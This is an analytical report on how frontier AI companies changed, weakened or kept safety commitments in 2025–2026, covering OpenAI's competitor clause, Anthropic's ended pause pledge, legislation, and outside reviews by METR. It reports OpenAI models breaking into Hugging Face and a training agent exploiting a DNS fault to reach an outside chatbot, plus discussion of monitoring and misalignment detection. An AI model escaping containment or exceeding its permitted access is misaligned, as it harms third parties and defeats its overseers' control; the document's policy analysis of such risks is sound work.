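In a 7 February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) restated that it could deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below. It could continue developing a model only if that score was "high" or below.

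Two months later, OpenAI replaced the rule. Its new framework allows the company to release a model with High capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The two rules might often lead to the same decision, because good safeguards could also lower a model's score under the old one. But the word "sufficiently" leaves more to the judgment of OpenAI's advisory group and leadership.

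OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category under the framework, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The revised framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI did not think persuasion met that definition. The same revision made AI self-improvement a separate category with its own thresholds, and introduced reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

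The most disputed change was the competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area of risk after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

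OpenAI reasoned that a careless release by another developer would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded to it. The clause could encourage a race to the bottom, which OpenAI says its conditions are meant to prevent.

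These conditions prevent one kind of race. If two companies both have this clause, the one with stronger safeguards can relax them towards the other's level but must stay above it, so the other company gains no new excuse to relax. The remaining danger comes from a developer with no such clause, because every other company then only has to keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's. The condition about overall risk offers limited protection here. Once one dangerous model is available, each further company may be right that its own release adds little risk, even though five such releases could together add a great deal.

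### Anthropic's promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic no longer made that commitment unconditionally in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

In its place, Anthropic listed what it would do in three situations involving competitors. In the first two, it promises to delay models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay such a model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. In the third, if a competitor has a much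 better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises work differently from OpenAI's clause.

| Situation | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Usual safeguards apply | Delays until it can show that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
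| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Usual safeguards apply | Delays until it matches them |
| A close rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May relax, but must stay stricter than the rival | No promise to delay |
| The company can't tell how careful its rivals are | Usual safeguards apply | Uses its judgment, but probably has no duty to delay |

The last row matters most in practice because AI companies know little about each other's internal safeguards. Under OpenAI's clause, uncertainty favours caution because the company needs evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards. Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals before it has to delay, so uncertainty favours going ahead.

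Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also cited three practical difficulties when it announced version 3.0.

Anthropic's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Federal politics had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited, for example, a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that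 security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Critics can reply that a pause commitment is meant for exactly this situation. If nobody can yet build adequate safeguards, a company can still stop, however much it would lose. Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. The main thing it had learned by 2026 was that governments were not helping.

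Anthropic would reply that stopping alone could make the world less safe. That depends on how much its research and example improve other companies' conduct, and on whether a pause by a leading developer would push governments to act. Both are hard to estimate, and Anthropic has an interest in rating its own usefulness highly. But the argument is not absurd, and if a company sincerely believed it, keeping the old promise would have been wrong.

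Version 3.0 also introduced the risk reports and the safety roadmap. In the reports, Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk compared with other companies' models. The roadmap's goals are explicitly not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to make them easier just because it has failed to meet them.

### The index's finding on pause pledges

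In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made the pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change and that Google DeepMind restore its earlier position.

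The finding came from the exercise that produced the institute's company grades. The seven reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers read evidence on each company, chose how much weight to give each indicator, and explained their grades in writing. Most of the evidence was public. Five of the nine companies, including the four that had weakened their pledges, also answered a survey. The institute kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

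Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. This affects how much weight to give the reviewers' view that the changes were bad, but it matters much less for the claim that the wording changed, which Anthropic's own documents confirm.

The finding is less accurate for OpenAI. The April 2025 framework still required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The competitor clause kept this requirement but weakened it by letting OpenAI lower the standard for adequate safeguards in some circumstances.

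By the summer of 2026, companies were again talking about pauses, this time coordinated ones. The index reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would also support a pause. All three endorsements depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify. Semafor reported that under Hassabis's plan for a standards body, developers would submit new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

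A joint pause would avoid the problem Anthropic described, in which careful companies stop while careless ones carry on. But until there is an agreement, a company that promises to stop only if everyone else does gives up nothing, and nobody can show that it has broken its promise.

### Changes that made frameworks stricter

A list of weakened commitments is a biased sample, because companies often loosen one part of a policy and tighten another on the same day. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it also published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework that added a procedure for preventing misuse, an approach to AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control, and recommendations on where developers most need to guard against theft.

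Anthropic's October 2024 revision also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. According to the change log, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also began to require a positive argument that a model was far from any dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. But reaching the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. It would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation.

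The largest recent tightening was at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company had also paused two weeks of one kind of training and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

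Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which had slowed down, with Anthropic, which had just published a 186-page report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Anthropic was going ahead despite its stronger reputation for caution. This doesn't show that it was careless, because the two companies' models and safeguards were different.

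OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections released with it as significantly stronger. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, but it was still rewriting the framework in August. Outsiders therefore had no settled public standard for judging whether the new protections were enough.

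OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, publication and settling disputes. It is one of the clearest improvements in any company's practice, but the institute's index could not count it because evidence collection closed in June.

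### The legislative calendar

If companies used promises mainly to hold off laws, we would expect them to have weakened those promises when laws became less likely. The dates only partly support this.

| Date | Change | Legislation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its superalignment team | SB 1047 is before California's legislature |
| February 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge | Governor Newsom has vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump has revoked President Biden's order |
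| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | California and New York are considering new bills, and the EU is drafting its Code of Practice |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its unconditional pause commitment | SB 53 is in force, New York's law is signed, and Trump has ordered challenges to state laws |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI tightens its safeguards | Congress is considering rival AI bills, and midterm elections are approaching |

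Google's decision to drop its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance best fits the idea that companies weaken commitments when the threat of regulation recedes. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Trump's inauguration. But SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risks and would not have forbidden companies to work on weapons, so its defeat gave Google little reason to drop this pledge. Google may have cared more about the new administration as a customer than as a regulator.

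OpenAI's failure to supply the computing power it had promised contradicts the explanation, because it happened while the threat of legislation was growing. The competitor clause also fits poorly. Federal legislation looked remote when OpenAI published the clause in April 2025, but three other legislative processes were under way, and a company thinking only about those would probably not have chosen that month to publish a way out of its own rules.

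Anthropic cited the "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for giving up its promise to pause. It meant that governments were not providing the coordination it had counted on, not that the threat of law had passed. State law may also have mattered, because the California and New York laws do not require a company to promise a pause. Anthropic could therefore give up its own promise without falling below what either state required.

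SB 53 may also have given companies a reason to promise less, since it punishes broken promises. This probably had little influence on Anthropic, because the fines are low and the company handles legal compliance in separate documents. The effect could grow if legislators raise the fines without setting minimum standards for what companies must promise in their frameworks.

### Competition and unworkable promises

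Growing competition explains more of the changes. A week after Google dropped its pledge, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. Google cited competition as one of its reasons, OpenAI's clause is entirely about competitors, and Anthropic's argument depends on competitors too. Competition for chips is also the most likely reason the superalignment team did not get enough of them.

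But competition gives little evidence of why a company made a promise. It makes the promise harder to keep, and a commitment that constrains a company is supposed to hold even then. A promise that a company drops because its rivals are catching up has failed as a constraint, even if the company made it sincerely and never mentioned it to a legislator.

Unusually, Anthropic changed its promise before competition had tested it. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic acted on a forecast that outsiders can't yet check.

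The last explanation, that companies learned their promises were unworkable, fits only part of Anthropic's change. Anthropic's experience with biological tests is evidence that a fixed threshold can be hard to apply, and the company explained specifically what went wrong. Google did not argue that declining to build weapons had proved impossible. OpenAI could have given a research team a known quantity of computing power, and its competitor clause dealt with a possible future event rather than a rule that had failed.

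### Which promises behaved like credibility assets

The promise of computing power fits the credibility-asset hypothesis best. OpenAI announced a striking number that outsiders could not check, and the computing power did not reach the researchers it was meant for. The announcement also came about two weeks before the White House commitments of July 2023. But OpenAI may have been addressing scientists it hoped to hire as much as officials, and the team's leaders seem to have believed in the promise. The case is better evidence that a company can gain from a promise without keeping it than that OpenAI planned to do so.

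Google's pledge also earned credibility, mostly with its own employees. It lasted more than six years, far longer than the controversy that produced it and longer than a purely tactical promise would need to. Its removal suggests that Google no longer thought it needed that credibility, or that it valued military work more, and neither reason has much to do with forestalling a law.

Of these cases, OpenAI's competitor clause least fits the view that companies made safety commitments only for appearances. A company with that motive would be unlikely to publish the conditions under which it might relax its safeguards, or to promise to announce when it had done so. Publishing those conditions in advance made OpenAI look less committed and drew criticism. In 2026 the company also accepted real delays under the framework that contained the clause.

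Anthropic's revision supports both sides. Anthropic ended the unconditional pause in the same announcement that credited its policy with helping to inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code. The first goals on its new roadmap included a set of proposals for a "regulatory ladder", rules that grow stricter as risks increase. So Anthropic was still using the policy to influence legislation after removing its most demanding promise, as the credibility-asset hypothesis predicts.

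A company that valued the pause commitment only for the trust it earned would have had strong reason to keep it in February 2026. The commitment barely restricted the company, the feared situation had not arisen by Anthropic's own account, and withdrawing the promise was certain to bring criticism. Such a company might still have decided that revising the commitment early would do less damage than publicly breaking it later, but the credibility-asset hypothesis needs that added assumption to explain the change. A company that took its promises literally would have wanted to withdraw one it no longer expected to keep.

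## When commitments have bound the company

Companies kept to some of their limits in 2026 even when doing so cost them money. Anthropic lost military business over two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models and shelved a model it had been about to release. These decisions are the best evidence against the view that safety commitments are only for show. But a careful company might have made the same decisions without publishing a commitment, so it matters whether a commitment influenced them. A commitment can also bind a company legally, whatever the company intended when making it.

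### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After months of failed talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. President Trump banned the company across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it.

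Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and the order to contractors. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that she called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk because of the uses it refused to allow. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military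 operation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this refusal, because its thresholds concern what a model can do and not which customers may use it. The two limits were conditions of use, which Anthropic defended publicly by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Anthropic was willing to compromise somewhat on military use, having already relaxed an earlier ban. In February 2026, only weeks before the designation, it also gave up its unconditional promise to pause, which had not yet cost it much, but it kept the two limits at great expense.

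Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned sale of shares. Because it is suing over these losses, it has reason to estimate them generously, but losing the Pentagon as a customer is expensive on any estimate. When Anthropic first refused, it could not have known how far Hegseth would go, since no American company had faced such a designation. Its later conduct is stronger evidence that the commitments bound it, because it kept both limits for at least six months after learning the consequences.

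The refusal earned Anthropic little favour with the officials then in power, and Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives. Refusing may have won some trust from Democrats, customers and potential recruits, and conceding after such a public quarrel would have been embarrassing. The dispute also did not shut the company out of the White House, where Amodei signed the accord with Trump four days after the appeals court ruled. Still, a company that mainly wanted access to this administration would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. The dispute comes close to the best test of whether a commitment is a constraint or a credibility asset, which is a case where a company loses money by keeping its word and gains nothing from officials.

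It is also evidence that the company cares about these two uses, since an indifferent company would have had no reason to give up the business. But officials can't infer from it that the company is careful in other areas, because a company can refuse to build autonomous weapons and still be careless about containing its models during training.

If the appeals ruling stands, such commitments will become harder to keep. Other suppliers now know that they can be lawfully blacklisted for limiting military use, and some may decide not to publish such a limit.

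### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's response to the events of July and August 2026 shows a clearer link between a published threshold and a company's conduct. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August, it determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, "irrespective of deployment plans". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model.

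The framework doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. The company attributed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning partly to the Hugging Face breach, which would have alarmed any developer. It also concluded that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided. But OpenAI added monitoring and security for Astra because the model fell into a category the company had defined in advance.

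OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring uses 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so monitoring uses less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power.

TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The threat may have affected how OpenAI presented its decision, but it cannot explain the restrictions OpenAI imposed immediately after the breach in July. Sanders was also in the Senate minority, so he had little power to carry it out.

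A second failure followed on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task exploited a fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers at two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese article on OpenAI's own account. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause also covered the models' use of tools.

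The timings allow a rare check on a published standard. In August, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September, the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. If the alert was top priority, staff missed the standard by about two hours. OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It has also built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

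It is harder to tell whether the framework caused the September pause. OpenAI had confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, so the framework required adequate safeguards during development, and a leak to the internet was a good reason to doubt them. But a company with no framework might also have stopped after a second escape in three months. The pause delayed OpenAI's work on its most capable models by about eleven days, which is significant in a close race.

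On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's public commitment in August to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. However, OpenAI had not published a standard specific enough for outsiders to see where the bar was, or to say that releasing the model would have broken a promise.

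The delay was fairly short. By 17 November, OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. OpenAI therefore lost some weeks of sales and the work it had put into a finished model, but remained among the leading developers.

News of the delay came the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House, and a critic could point to that timing. But OpenAI may not have chosen the date, because The Wall Street Journal broke the story. The timing was also commercially awkward, since Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day.

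OpenAI sought influence during these months. In September, it announced its support for four California bills, including one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. It also offered to develop industry standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". The pauses made these proposals more credible, but they also took up time the company could have spent training models. This fits the hypothesis that commitments constrain a company and make it more credible at the same time.

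### When a broken promise breaks the law

Three kinds of American law can attach consequences to a safety promise that a company made voluntarily.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order |
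| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to follow the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities law on share offerings | Investors who bought the shares | An important fact that is false in, or missing from, the offering documents | Compensation for investors' losses |

Under consumer law, a claim can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive. In 2024, for example, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that advertised a safeguard it had never tested could face a similar case.

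A pause commitment fits this law less well, because it protects the public rather than the customer specifically. Someone paying for help with spreadsheets might not care whether the company stopped training another model. The FTC generally presumes that a company's express claims matter to customers, but the company could try to prove otherwise. A first case also seldom brings a large fine. The greater risk is a fine for later breaking the order that resolves it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order on privacy.

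SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk directly, so California does not have to show that any customer was misled. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, so a campaign group that catches a company breaking its framework has to persuade the state to act.

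SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework that it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses this law, covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models that it uses internally. The rule that mattered most in August, on safeguards during development, comes from the separate Preparedness Framework. Unless the *Frontier Governance Framework* contains an equivalent rule, California may be unable to directly enforce the promise that most clearly changed OpenAI's conduct. The ban on misleading statements, however, could apply to claims in either document.

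Claims under securities law could involve much more money. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Once it sells them, investors can sue over important errors or omissions in its offering documents without proving intent to mislead. The federal protection for listed companies' honest forecasts does not cover a company's first public offering.

Securities law does most for safety when a hidden danger later damages the share price, because shareholders can recover money only if they lost it. A company that quietly relaxed an expensive safeguard might make them richer, even if it left the public less safe. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, because a reasonable investor would not rely on them.

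None of these laws requires a company to be careful if it never claimed to be. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to address that gap. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state could make that allegation even against a company that had promised nothing.

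OpenAI's published commitments could still matter as evidence. California might argue that a company with a framework for dangerous hacking abilities had plainly foreseen the danger. OpenAI might reply that following such a framework shows reasonable care. AI companies also face pressure not to slow down together, because the subscribers in the antitrust suit object to the leading developers' agreeing to do so.

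Lawsuits could make companies less candid as well. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the company's safety advisory group decides. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach although SB 53 did not require it to. If plaintiffs base expensive claims on such disclosures, the company's lawyers will have good reason to argue for disclosing less.

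### Why enforceable promises may become vaguer

Penalties for broken promises give AI companies a reason to write vaguely, as they did with the privacy policies that the FTC enforced. Larger penalties should strengthen this effect. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that it will have to depart from a precise promise. If doing so would bring one maximum fine under SB 53, the expected cost is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. If investors could win $500 million, the expected cost would be $50 million, and the company's lawyers would probably want vaguer wording.

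So far there is little evidence that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. The best-known example of looser wording, OpenAI's switch to "sufficiently minimize", came five months before Governor Newsom signed the law.

Companies may instead describe their practices rather than make promises. OpenAI's August document gives precise figures, but it presents them as what the company does now or aims to do. This offers little legal protection, since a false description of present practice is easier to prove than a broken intention. But a description doesn't commit the company to anything in the future. Heavier penalties might therefore lead companies to describe their current safeguards accurately but make fewer promises about future ones.

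### What an outside reviewer can establish

Penalties for false statements work only if someone can find out whether a statement is true. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. Outsiders could not judge that claim themselves, but METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was able to examine part of the case for it.

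Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight main claims, some much more confident than others, which lets a reviewer find the weak step. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally. If such misalignment did exist, however, it thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A document written purely to reassure officials would probably not include that second estimate.

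METR's review appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

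If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do much harm, a good safety record is weak evidence that Anthropic's commitments are working. That reason for reassurance will also disappear as the models improve.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review can therefore correct the impression a company's published account leaves, even if every sentence in that account is true.

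Still, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so they could test its reasoning but not look for evidence that Anthropic had omitted or missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. This speaks well of Anthropic, but a company with a veto can keep the most critical reviews from the public.

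METR had much more access for the work it published on 5 November, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything METR's findings depended on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible safety concern, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

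METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated that threshold after its previous risk report.

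METR cannot make Anthropic act on a finding, though its criticism can lead to changes. After reviewing the February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Five days after METR published the November review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's finding may have prompted this, or Anthropic's lawyers may have worried that investors could sue if the filing left it out. Anthropic based the statement on models it expected to build, so it still did not concede that the July models had met the threshold.
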